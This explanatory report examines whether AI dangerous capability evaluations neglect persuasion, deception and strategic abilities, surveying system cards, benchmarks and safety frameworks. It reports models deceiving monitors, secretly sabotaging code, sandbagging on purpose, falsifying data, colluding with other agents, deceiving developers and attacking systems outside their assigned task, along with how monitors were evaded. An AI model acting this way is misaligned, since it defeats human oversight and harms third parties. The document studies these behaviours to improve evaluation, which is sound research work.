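# Do dangerous capability evaluations give too little weight to social and strategic abilities?

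## What do dangerous capability evaluations test, and what are social and strategic abilities?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause or enable severe harm, such as breaking into a power company's control systems or coaching an amateur through producing a pathogen. The companies that build the most advanced models, called frontier models, run these tests before release, as do some governments and independent research groups. The results influence whether a company releases a model, who gets access to it and what safeguards it has.

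Most of this testing covers knowledge, reasoning and technical work in biology, hacking and AI research. Less of it covers social and strategic abilities, such as persuading people, bargaining with them, forming alliances, noticing when they lie, and sticking to a plan while they push back. Researchers disagree about whether that is a mistake. Some think the present tests miss the abilities an AI system would most need to do great harm. Others think the tests rightly focus on the most immediate dangers, and still others doubt that anyone can yet measure social abilities well enough for the results to guide a decision.

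### Ability, harm and inclination

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines an evaluation broadly as a structured test of what a model can do in a given domain. An ordinary benchmark, such as a set of mathematics problems with a percentage score, fits that definition. A dangerous capability evaluation must also be linked to a particular harm. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats this as a question of added risk, meaning how much closer the model brings a given person or group to a given harmful outcome, compared with the tools they already have.

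Researchers call that difference uplift, and its size depends a good deal on where they look for it. In one study that CSIS cites, people without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus if they had a frontier model instead of the internet alone. In another, 153 participants went into an actual laboratory, and there the models made no significant difference to whether people completed the multi-stage work. (The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so it is a poor guide to what today's could do.)

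*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes propensity, which is what a model tends to do, from capability, which is what it is able to do. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has used one set of tasks to test both. ExploitGym is a collection of 869 known flaws in real software, and OpenAI uses it to measure whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also tested propensity by giving models the hardest of these tasks along with a chance to break into the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went after the forbidden targets in 56% of the tests that simulated the benchmark. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did, although it is much better at hacking. Models can also show a propensity for actions beyond their capability.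 In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag et al. (2026) found that models under pressure frequently chose high-risk tools for actions they could not have carried out unaided.

Capability and propensity are hard to separate in the case of deception. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of commitments for companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, lists the ability to deceive as a capability and the tendency to deceive as a propensity. Its glossary defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, including when a model notices a test and underperforms on purpose. A developer who reports "deception" results may therefore have measured how often a model misleads its overseers, which is useful to know but is little evidence of whether the model could fool a wary stranger.

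### From threat model to safeguard

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, sets out most of the reasoning that developers and governments use to design dangerous capability evaluations in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. They start with a threat model, a step-by-step account of how an AI system could lead to a particular severe harm. From this they identify the obstacles that now stop people from causing that harm, and the abilities in a model that would remove them. Testing such an ability directly is often too dangerous, as with the ability to cause a mass poisoning. Evaluators therefore use a proxy, a safer task that calls on the same skill, and have to show that it is a good stand-in. AISI also wants evaluators to say in advance which test results would count as crossing a capability threshold, the level of ability at which extra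 safeguards become necessary.

Hacking evaluations illustrate the whole chain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, starts from scenarios such as a self-spreading attack on widely used software or an intrusion into the financial system with multibillion-dollar consequences. One proxy was ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can produce working attacks on 41 known flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a second version from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff, and also had its experts watch Astra attack a hardened browser without giving it any ideas. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but the build it attacked turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to make the attack work on the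 official release.

A model reaches Critical, OpenAI's top threshold for hacking, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached this threshold. The company had already delayed parts of the model's development and release. It also added monitoring that can halt a task midway and limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers.

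An ability that appears in no threat model is left out at the start of this process. It gets no proxy or threshold, so a high score on it would trigger nothing. It therefore matters a great deal who writes the threat models. OpenAI writes its own, with advice from outside experts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that an internal group approves the results and that no third party validates them.

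### Exams, practical jobs and other people

Arguments about evaluations often conflate abilities that should be considered separately. Academic skill is performance on tests of knowledge and reasoning whose answers can be checked. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for combining dangerous capability tests into one profile, mentions two well-known examples: WMDP, which covers hazardous knowledge, and GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions. A typical item might ask which of four chemicals gives off a toxic gas on contact with acid. Such questions have one right answer, so a program can mark thousands of them in minutes.

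A technical task is a practical job with a checkable result. In ExploitGym, the model receives a program's source code, a description of a flaw and an input that triggers the flaw. The model must then break into a copy of the program running on another machine and bring back a string of characters generated for that attempt. Security knowledge earns no credit unless the attack works.

Social ability is skill at working out what others believe, want and will do, and at influencing them. Strategic ability is skill at pursuing a goal over many steps while others respond and circumstances change. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test, a game called Make-me-say, as part of Google DeepMind's work on manipulation. In conversation, the model has to get a person to say a particular word, chosen beforehand. The person doesn't know this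 is the aim. Scoring is simple because the person either says the word or doesn't, but the difficulty depends on who the person is and how suspicious they are.

Current tests are less academic than those of a few years ago, so "too much academic, not enough social" no longer sums up the complaint about them as well as it did. Biology tests in particular used to rely heavily on multiple-choice questions, and OpenAI now uses tests such as TroubleshootingBench. To make it, scientists with PhDs wrote up laboratory procedures they had used themselves, introduced a realistic mistake and described the failed result. The model has to work out what went wrong. This is still a written test, but it draws on hands-on experience that is not available online. Astra scored 48.4%, against 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile of a group of twelve. In a newer test, the model gets a computer to work on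 and laboratory measurements for 5,000 variants of a virus's outer shell, and has to predict the measurements for 1,100 more.

Hacking tests were practical earlier and have become more so. OpenAI has retired its older capture-the-flag exercises, puzzles in which the model searches for a hidden string on a target computer, because recent models solve nearly all of them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records that the best models in 2023 managed cyber tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience, and that in 2025 they began to complete tasks that typically require ten years or more.

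The tests now go well beyond exam questions, though mostly into laboratory and computer tasks. Neither exam questions nor technical tasks involve someone who can change their mind, and that similarity matters more here than their differences. The browser that Astra attacked for 41 hours was a hard target, but the attack did not involve a person who could become suspicious, call a colleague or offer a deal.

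### The abilities at issue

Persuasion, the most studied of the social abilities, is changing what people believe or do through communication. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons they can inspect. For a safety evaluation, the scale or the target also matters. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* uses the term "harmful manipulation" only for strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, so a chatbot that talks one customer into a more expensive phone contract would not qualify.

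Some other abilities get less attention. Negotiation is reaching an agreement with a party whose interests partly conflict with yours, on the best terms you can get. It overlaps with persuasion, but a good negotiator can find a trade without changing the other side's beliefs. Coalition building is bringing several parties together behind a common course of action and keeping them together, which requires predicting how they will treat each other as well as how they will treat you. Deception detection is telling when someone is lying or hiding something. It is often used defensively, but people running a plot also need it to spot informers.

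Long-horizon strategy means pursuing a distant goal through many steps against people who adapt. A long task is not necessarily strategic in this sense. A model that spends two days repairing a large program has to plan and recover from its own errors. A general or a campaign manager must also account for how each move changes what the opponent does next.

### The 2023 list

Researchers considered these abilities from early on. Shevlane and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres, published their framework in May 2023, before most companies had a safety policy for frontier models. They proposed testing for dangerous capabilities and, separately, for the propensity to use them harmfully, and gave what they called a non-exhaustive list of nine capabilities. The right-hand column below applies the definitions given above and is not part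 of their framework.

| Capability | What it includes | Kind of ability |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Finding and exploiting software flaws; evading defenders | Technical, partly strategic |
| Deception | Telling believable lies, predicting their effect, passing as human | Social |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shaping beliefs, even towards falsehoods; getting people to act against their inclination | Social |
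| Political strategy | Gaining and using influence among many actors | Social and strategic |
| Weapons acquisition | Obtaining existing weapons or helping to build new ones | Academic and technical |
| Long-horizon planning | Plans with many dependent steps, adapted to obstacles and adversaries | Strategic |
| AI development | Building new AI systems or strengthening existing ones | Technical |
| Situational awareness | Knowing that it is a model, and whether it is in training, testing or use | Neither; self-knowledge |
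| Self-proliferation | Escaping its environment, earning money, running other AI systems | Technical, partly social |

Four of the nine capabilities are entirely social or strategic. Two more are partly so, because evading defenders requires anticipating how people will respond, and one suggested route to self-proliferation is suborning an engineer. The emphasis is less surprising given that the framework counts disruption of the social and political order as an extreme risk, up to the widespread disempowerment of publics and governments. It also counts deaths in the tens of thousands and damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

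However, the list omits detecting deception, and it has no separate entries for negotiation or coalition building, though political strategy comes close to both. Its only example of how political skill might show is a high score in forecasting competitions on world affairs. Such a competition is like an exam whose answers become known only later, and many good forecasters would be bad politicians.

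Shevlane and colleagues also point out that the worst scenarios involve several capabilities together, and that a model need not have them all, because a user or hired help can fill in what is missing. A model can therefore be dangerous without social abilities if its user has them, as when a skilled con artist uses it only to write code. But a model that is good with people could find humans to do whatever it cannot do itself.

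### The Gemini pilot

Google DeepMind soon tested its Gemini 1.0 models for some of the abilities on the list. The technical report, *Gemini* (2023), summarises tests of hacking, persuasion and deception, self-proliferation, situational awareness, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The chemical tests used more than 360 closed-ended questions. The biological, radiological and nuclear tests used multiple-choice questions and 50 adversarial prompts per subject, with experts judging the replies. The hacking tests used capture-the-flag exercises. The models solved some entry-level exercises but struggled when the work required longer exploration and planning.

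The persuasion and deception tests put the models into one-to-one conversations with human participants. In some cases a model deceived or influenced the person it was talking to, but the overall results were "mixed", a vague term that the summary gives no numbers to clarify. The models still did better here than in self-proliferation, where the agents were not close to succeeding at most tasks, or in situational awareness, where they generally failed to notice their opportunities without hints. Political strategy had no test of its own, and long-horizon planning came up only as a weakness in the hacking exercises.

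A fuller paper by Mary Phuong and colleagues followed in 2024, with persuasion and deception as one of four areas. When *FUSE* summarized that work in September 2026, it listed hacking, self-proliferation and self-reasoning but not persuasion, though one line in a literature review is weak evidence. Google's own later reporting is better evidence. The safety summary in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) covers weapons risks, hacking, machine learning research and deceptive alignment (the worry that a model might behave well only because it knows it is being tested), but not persuasion. These omissions don't show whether developers dropped the social half of the 2023 list, renamed it, or moved it into another kind of testing.

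## How is evaluation effort divided between the different kinds of ability?

The answer depends heavily on how effort is measured. MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, has 115,700 questions, all of which a computer can mark. The hardened browser that GPT-6 Astra broke into is a single task, but the model spent 41 hours on it while OpenAI's experts watched. MMLU gets over 100,000 times as much effort as the browser task if we count questions, but the same amount if we count tests. The browser task probably took more staff time, and it certainly had more influence, because it helped to put Astra over OpenAI's top threshold for hacking, while MMLU scores don't count towards any of the company's thresholds.

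The choice of measure matters most for social abilities, because a good test of them probably needs human participants. A persuasion experiment with a thousand participants would be expensive but would count as only one test. Money might be the fairest measure, but developers publish too little about their costs for anyone to add them up. That leaves the number of questions, the number of tests, the people who take part and the decisions that depend on the results.

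### Exam questions

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) counted how many benchmark questions test each of 13 capabilities and nine propensities, following the lists in the EU's Code of Practice. They searched the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google for benchmarks the companies use, picked five, and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. The six contain 194,955 questions. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label every question with the capabilities and propensities it tests, and a question could get more than one label.

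Most of the labels were for propensities. More than 100,000 questions were labelled "tendency to hallucinate", usually because the model that sorted the questions treated a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. Only 11,696 labels were for capabilities, and 9,502 of those were for "processing multiple modalities", which means handling images, sound and other data as well as text. Prandi and colleagues call that figure an artefact. Most of the questions behind it are plain text that mentions something visual, such as a geometry problem that describes a diagram. The table therefore gives each share twice.

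| Capability label | Labels | Share of all 11,696 | Share without "multiple modalities" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing multiple modalities | 9,502 | 81.2% | – |
| Long-horizon planning, forecasting or strategising | 851 | 7.3% | 38.8% |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| Controlling physical systems | 277 | 2.4% | 12.6% |
| Using tools | 191 | 1.6% | 8.7% |
| Learning new tasks | 169 | 1.4% | 7.7% |
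| Offensive hacking | 31 | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 17 | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Reasoning about itself | 11 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Autonomy | 5 | under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| AI research and development | 0 | 0% | 0% |

(The paper's figures for "multiple modalities" in the six benchmarks add up to 10,002, not 9,502. The slip doesn't affect the right-hand column.)

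By this count, social and strategic questions far outnumber questions about hacking and weapons. Planning and manipulation have 1,493 labels between them, or 68% once the artefact is removed. Hacking and weapons have 48, or about 2%. This is the reverse of what one would expect if evaluations neglected social abilities. Colluding with other AI systems, which the Code lists as a propensity, got no labels.

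Prandi and colleagues also measure how well the questions cover the Code's four main risks. They assign 88% of the questions to harmful manipulation and less than 2% each to hacking, weapons and loss of control. The imbalance looks even more extreme here because they treat hallucination, social bias and "multiple modalities" as components of manipulation. Only 642 of the 171,846 questions in that group are labelled as manipulation itself.

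There are good reasons not to take the 31-to-one ratio at face value, chiefly the choice of benchmarks. Nobody designed these six to warn of dangerous abilities, and tests designed for that purpose are missing. Prandi and colleagues' survey shows that OpenAI and Anthropic were using tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, but the final six include none of them. Adding a single company's tests reverses the ranking. For Astra, OpenAI used four written biology tests with 646 questions in total, and five sets of hacking challenges with 1,377. Including these brings hacking and weapons to 2,071 items, while the social and strategic labels still have 1,493. The zero for AI research also applies only to these six benchmarks, since OpenAI ran five tests of that ability on Astra.

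The labels are also a weak guide to what a question measures. Of the 642 manipulation labels, 300 belong to Big-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles, and 245 to MMLU. Big-Bench Hard includes word puzzles in which one person says that a second is lying, the second says that a third tells the truth, and the solver has to work out who is honest. A sorter could reasonably file these under deception, but they test logic, and a model can solve them without influencing anybody. Prandi and colleagues noticed the same problem with the label "misalignment with human intent", because most of the questions given that label were about ethical theories. Two thirds of the planning labels also come from Big-Bench Hard, where there is no opponent to interfere with the plan.

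Finally, the check on the sorting was too small to test the labels that matter here. Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions, and Gemini's agreement with them on capabilities was 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is respectable for the common labels, but if the full counts are right, a sample drawn that way would contain about two manipulation questions and most likely no hacking questions. The true number of manipulation questions could easily be half or double the count of 642.

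### Fifty benchmarks for deception

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, surveyed 50 benchmarks for deception in language models, a narrower field where social ability ought to be prominent. They recorded several things about each benchmark, including what the model misrepresents (the outside world, its confidence, its reasoning, its sources, its abilities, its future actions or its goals) and whether the benchmark is about deceiving users, evaluators or the developers who train the model.

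Their coding of how the model misleads is the most useful part. Fabrication is stating something false. Omission is leaving out something the listener needed to know. Pragmatic distortion is misleading with true statements, as when a fund advertises the one year in ten it beat the market. Shi and colleagues also distinguish behavioural deception, which is a side effect of training, from strategic deception, which the model selects because it serves some objective. Suppose a model falsely tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement. It may have just produced a plausible sentence, it may have learned that agreeing with users earns good ratings, or it may be pursuing an aim that the user's false belief would serve. The sentence is the same in each case, so a benchmark that scores only the sentence can't distinguish them.

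All 50 benchmarks test fabrication, but only 18% test omission. Three partly cover pragmatic distortion, though none has it as its main subject. These are WOLF, a hidden-role game with a category for misdirection; ELEPHANT, which tests whether models go along with a user's framing of events; and PersuSafety, which covers unethical persuasion. Of the 50 benchmarks, 42% concern facts about the world and 58% concern behavioural deception. Few test for false claims about sources or about the model's own abilities.

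Shi and colleagues give mostly practical reasons for this pattern. Testing for omission requires deciding what the model should have mentioned, and testing for distortion requires judging what a listener would infer. A false date can be identified without either judgment. They also think distortion may be especially dangerous, because ordinary fact-checking does not catch it.

The figure of "50 deception benchmarks" greatly overstates how much evaluators test the social skill of deceiving. Under the survey's definition, a model that invents a book title has deceived its reader, even though a library catalogue is enough to expose the error. Checking answers against the facts doesn't measure how convincing a lie is. The benchmarks on negotiation and hidden-role games come much closer to testing this skill, because the model has to convince other players. They belong to the strategic group,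 which Shi and colleagues describe as still in its early days.

### The tests behind a release

Companies rarely use public benchmarks to decide whether to release a model. They report the tests they do use in system cards, and OpenAI's card for Astra has enough detail to classify each one. A simple method is to count each named test once, regardless of its size, under the threshold it informs. This count excludes open-ended attacks by experts and tests of whether safeguards hold.

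| What the test informs | OpenAI's own tests | Outside testers' tests |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical threshold | 10 | 7 |
| Hacking threshold | 8 | 3 |
| AI self-improvement threshold | 5 | 0 |
| Any threshold for persuasion, negotiation or other social ability | 0 | 0 |

Four of the ten biology tests are written tests of laboratory know-how. In the largest, virologists describe an experiment that has gone wrong, sometimes with a picture, and the model has to pick out every true statement from a list of up to ten. Astra scored 56% on this test, while 36 virologists averaged 22%. In the other six, the model has to make predictions or designs, for example predicting how mutations change a protein's function or which bat coronaviruses can enter the cells of which mammals. OpenAI is retiring two of the ten tests.

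The hacking tests include six automated tests and two long attacks, one on the browser and one on an operating system. In SRE-Bench, which is new to the card, the model must work out how compiled programs function without seeing their source code. Astra fully solved 99% of the problems when given four attempts at each.

To test for AI self-improvement, OpenAI collected 41 bugs from its own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%. In four other tests, it had to write fast code for OpenAI's own hardware, speed up the training of a small language model, improve an open-source model within five hours on one chip, and enter 72 machine learning competitions. A human research team also has to agree on what to try and persuade someone to fund it, but none of the five tests includes this work.

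None of the 33 tests measures social ability. Whether any measures strategic ability is a little less clear. CyScenarioBench, one of three hacking suites run by the security company Irregular, consists of long attacks, and Astra solved nine of its ten challenges at least once. Another Irregular suite includes evasion challenges, on which Astra's success rate was 52%, compared with 100% in the suite's other two categories. These tests come closest to a contest with an opponent, though OpenAI's summary mentions no defender who adapts to the attack.

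The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, show the same three categories. Under each, OpenAI now separates tests used in threshold decisions from "additional informational assessments". AI self-improvement has also become more important. EconoTimes, in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), reported that the new model reached the High level in that category, which GPT-6 Astra had not.

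### Deception under another heading

OpenAI tests for deception mostly in the parts of the card on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and monitorability (whether others can detect when it doesn't). These parts run from page 20 of the PDF to page 71, where the section with the dangerous capability tests begins. This answers part of the puzzle left by the 2023 list of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI, at least, has moved deception to another kind of testing, but it has not moved persuasion there.

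Four of the assessments test whether the model tends to deceive. One counts misleading statements at the end of coding jobs, such as a claim that the model ran a check when it did not. Another gives the model a task that needs a web search, disables the search tool, and records whether the model admits this. A third replays more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff and flags misconduct, including deception. The fourth comes from Apollo Research, which tests models for strategic deception. In one of Apollo's scenarios, a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100.

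Two more assessments concern contact with other AI agents, which is close to collusion, a category that got no labels in Prandi and colleagues' count. In one, a model with a browsing task comes across a message board where other agents encourage it to reveal private information or approve illicit access. Sol joined the conversation in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%, while Astra joined in 27% and never followed them. In the other, OpenAI searched the models' written reasoning during difficult hacking tasks for any thought of finding other agents, and found it in 43% of a sample of Sol's runs and under 4% of Astra's. These results concern willingness to collude and don't show how well either model could organise a group.

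In seven other tests, OpenAI orders the model to misbehave, or to do badly on purpose, and measures whether a monitor catches it. These look much more like tests of ability. In one, Astra did a real coding job while secretly carrying out sabotage, and a second AI model monitored it. In one run, Astra presented its sabotage as a permitted test, and a monitor that could see all of its reasoning and actions let it pass. In another test, OpenAI told Sol and Astra to give wrong answers on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, and to hide that they were doing it. A monitor that read their reasoning caught Sol nearly every time but Astra in under 11% of cases. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch such deliberate underperformance. If so, a low score on any of the 33 dangerous capability tests would be weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability.

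Fooling a monitor takes some social ability, because the model has to anticipate what the monitor will flag. But the monitor is an unusual target for deception, because it is a language model that reads a record of the work and has no memory of earlier deceptions.

With all 13 of these assessments included, 28% of the tests in Astra's card concern some kind of social behaviour. If only tests of ability count, the share is 7 out of 40, or just under 18%. If tests involving a monitor are also excluded, because a monitor is too unlike a person, the share is zero again.

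### Should tests of tendency count?

Tests of whether a model would deceive people can also count as tests of social ability, because a model that deceives someone has shown that it can. The result sets a minimum for its ability. These tests can also reveal social skills that the model wasn't asked to use. The UK's AISI tested whether Astra would stay within its instructions during a simulated hacking exercise where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. Its methods included inventing identities to deceive software developers and making honest contributions to a project to win trust before submitting harmful code. Other language models simulated the whole environment, so it's unclear whether a real developer would have been deceived.

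People who mainly fear that AI systems will escape human control have a further reason to count the alignment tests. The social ability that matters most to them is misleading the people in charge, and these tests directly target it.

But a low rate of deception is very poor evidence of a low ability to deceive, as Astra shows. In a later version of the broken search test, OpenAI found that Sol failed to mention the missing tool in 78% of runs and Astra in under 2%. Yet Astra was much better than Sol at hiding deliberate failure from a monitor. Using either the rate of deception or the ability to deceive to estimate the other would therefore have given the wrong answer.

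Apollo does not regard the low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because it had only three days for testing and because, at the highest setting for reasoning effort, the model's reasoning showed awareness of the test in about half of its samples. Good default behavior also offers little protection against a user who wants help deceiving people. When someone running a fraud asks the model to lie, it matters whether the model refuses and, if it doesn't, how convincing it is, but the coding and search tests don't measure either of these.

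It therefore seems best to count these tests as real work on deception, but in a separate column from tests of ability.

Anthropic keeps the two apart, as OpenAI does. Its launch announcement for Claude Mythos 5 lists deception among the misaligned actions covered by its automated alignment assessment. Going by the section numbers in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model, a biology test is in section 2 and the alignment results are in section 6. Anthropic evidently tests long-term business strategy too, since section 8 includes Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business.

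### People, computing time and decisions

Biology's share of the effort looks even larger when measured by the number of people involved. The comparison scores for three of OpenAI's biology tests came from 36 virologists, 19 scientists with PhDs and a further 12 PhD experts. Another 14 outside specialists advised on thresholds for the new tests, and 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders attended a two-day workshop on how an attack might unfold. The card mentions no people whom a model tried to persuade.

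Many people take part in tests where humans try to persuade models, rather than the reverse. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, keeps a public record of safety tests called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It includes contests in which members of the public try to break models' safeguards. In a November 2026 contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of their attempts worked.

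OpenAI has run related tests on dots, its always-on agents powered by Astra. Human testers posed as coworkers and tried to trick the agents into giving away data. In an automated version, each of 100 runs delivered 500 emails, of which 166 were attacks with realistic senders. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. OpenAI classifies these as security tests, but they are also the closest thing in the card to a test of deception detection. They measure it imperfectly, because an agent that checks every unusual payment with its owner will do well without knowing which sender is lying.

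Figures on computing time are scarce. One part of OpenAI's automated search for ways around Astra's hacking and biology safeguards used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to one chip running for almost 23 years. That estimate covers the model under attack but not the models attacking it. The computing time went to testing safeguards rather than measuring ability, but it shows how a category attracts resources once it has a threshold, because when a model crosses the threshold, the company has to build protections and test them.

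Gray Swan's tracker categorizes risks in almost the opposite way to OpenAI. It classes harmful manipulation as one of four catastrophic risks, alongside chemical weapons, biological weapons and loss of control, while security, which includes hacking, is one of five "general" risks. Its measurements differ less from OpenAI's than its categories do. The chemical and biological benchmarks, which cover 54 models each, test whether safeguards withstand attack. Other benchmarks measure how often agents cheat, flatter users or use dark patterns, which are design tricks that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. Nearly all of these benchmarks measure how models behave, so a model that is very good at changing people's minds but seldom tries would score well.

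The abilities differ most in whether they can delay or restrict a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two versions. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's High and Critical ratings, which determine what protections a model needs, exist only for biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement.

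Alignment tests can now also restrict a model's use. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced alignment evaluations that a model of Astra's class must pass before staff can use it widely. These could hold back a model that deceives too readily. But a model that had become far more persuasive would still pass if it behaved well in the tests, and its greater persuasiveness would not change any rating in OpenAI's system.

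## How do company safety policies and laws treat these abilities, and why?

OpenAI's first safety framework included persuasion among the four kinds of risk it tracked, alongside hacking, weapons and model autonomy (OpenAI, 2023). A safety framework is a company's published policy on which abilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical on each risk, and promised to release only those that scored Medium or below on all four with their safeguards in place. A model that still scored High for persuasion with safeguards could therefore not be released, even if its other scores were low.

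The persuasion scale compared models with human persuaders. A Low model was about as persuasive as a low-quality article, and a Medium model was about as persuasive as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper or a conversation with a typical person chosen at random. A High model had the effect of a "country-wide change agent". A Critical model could get almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest, and OpenAI thought such a model would be a powerful weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets.

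Much of OpenAI's reasoning was about cost. Strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, such as going door to door or polishing a podcast, but a model can produce persuasive content up to its own skill level for almost nothing. OpenAI thought even a model rated Medium would be like a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce, available for elections, marketing or scams.

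The persuasion category also included tests of deception and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away information or access. Strategic ability had no category of its own and was covered under model autonomy, where one way for a model to reach the Critical level was to survive and replicate with minimal human instruction. OpenAI expected such a model to make plans across many domains and thought it might adapt when people tried to shut it down.

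### The 2025 revision

OpenAI replaced this scheme in April 2025. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three Tracked Categories, which OpenAI still uses: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. Each has High and Critical thresholds. The framework also has five Research Categories, without thresholds, for abilities that could lead to severe harm but that OpenAI does not consider ready for full tracking. OpenAI promises to publish its evaluations for each Tracked Category, but for Research Categories it promises only summaries of its findings "where feasible".

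Persuasion is in neither group, and OpenAI has divided up what that category used to cover. The company now uses product rules, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and misuse investigations to deal with attempts to sway public opinion. The framework mentions social engineering in brackets under Long-range Autonomy, a Research Category for carrying out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. Another Research Category, Undermining Safeguards, includes deception, colluding with oversight models and planting weaknesses in safety code. The framework therefore still covers a model that tricks an employee out of a password during an attack or misleads its overseers, but no longer covers one that turns half a country against a vaccine.

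OpenAI also gave strategic abilities lower priority. It split model autonomy into three parts and kept only AI self-improvement as a Tracked Category. The other two, Long-range Autonomy and the ability to survive and replicate, became Research Categories because OpenAI thought the threat models for them were too immature.

### The five criteria

OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. It says persuasion does not fit these criteria, but it does not go through them one by one. The last two columns of the table give this report's application of OpenAI's definitions, not OpenAI's own verdicts.

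| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Persuasion | Long-horizon strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path to severe harm | Yes, if the target is well chosen | Yes |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Doubtful | Not yet, in OpenAI's view |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Usually no | Yes, if the plan's result is severe |
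| Net new | Not achievable with the tools of 2021 at that scale, by that actor or at that cost | Yes, on cost | Yes, if no human directs it |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly remedy it | Usually no; disputed for extreme ability | Depends on the plan's result |

Persuasion is excluded mainly because of the severity requirement, and OpenAI cites its definition of severe harm to explain the removal. Suppose a foreign government used a model to swing a close election. Nobody would have died and the damage would be hard to price, so the harm wouldn't count as severe unless the new government did something disastrous. By contrast, Shevlane and colleagues' 2023 framework treated disruption of the political order as an extreme risk in its own right. Losses from fraud are easier to price, but a scam would have to take $1,000 from each of 200 million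 people to do $200 billion of damage.

The fifth criterion also counts against ordinary persuasion. Propaganda usually works over weeks or months, which gives journalists time to expose it and opponents time to reply. Measurability is a weaker reason to exclude persuasion. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the Tracked Categories as areas with mature evaluations. Persuasion evaluations may well not be mature, but OpenAI had published a four-level scale for persuasion only 16 months earlier.

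Persuasion fits the remaining two criteria better. A model that could talk a few engineers into shutting down a national grid in midwinter could fairly directly cause thousands of deaths. The definition of "net new" includes outcomes that were possible in 2021 but only at a much higher cost, and OpenAI itself argued in 2023 that models make skilled persuasion almost free.

OpenAI was more lenient with AI self-improvement, which also doesn't kill anyone directly. The company tracks it because rapidly accelerating AI capabilities could have severe, hard-to-predict consequences and outpace efforts to keep the system under human control. One could say something similar about a model that can talk almost anyone into almost anything. Unlike persuasion, faster AI research would bring all the other tracked risks closer, and OpenAI has better tests for self-improvement. Still, the criteria evidently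 leave room for judgment about how indirect a path to harm can be.

The main obstacle for long-horizon strategy is measurement. A model that can plan and run an attack by itself is as dangerous as the attack, so the other criteria are fairly easy to meet. OpenAI may make something a Research Category either because it needs more threat modelling before anyone can measure it rigorously, or because it causes no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against other risks. Both reasons seem to apply to long-horizon strategy.

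OpenAI may still require a report on safeguards against a misaligned model if a model is capable of long-range autonomy and also reaches High or Critical in a Tracked Category, but it lists this only as a "potential response". In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety policies, points out that it's unclear whether or when OpenAI will measure abilities in the Research Categories.

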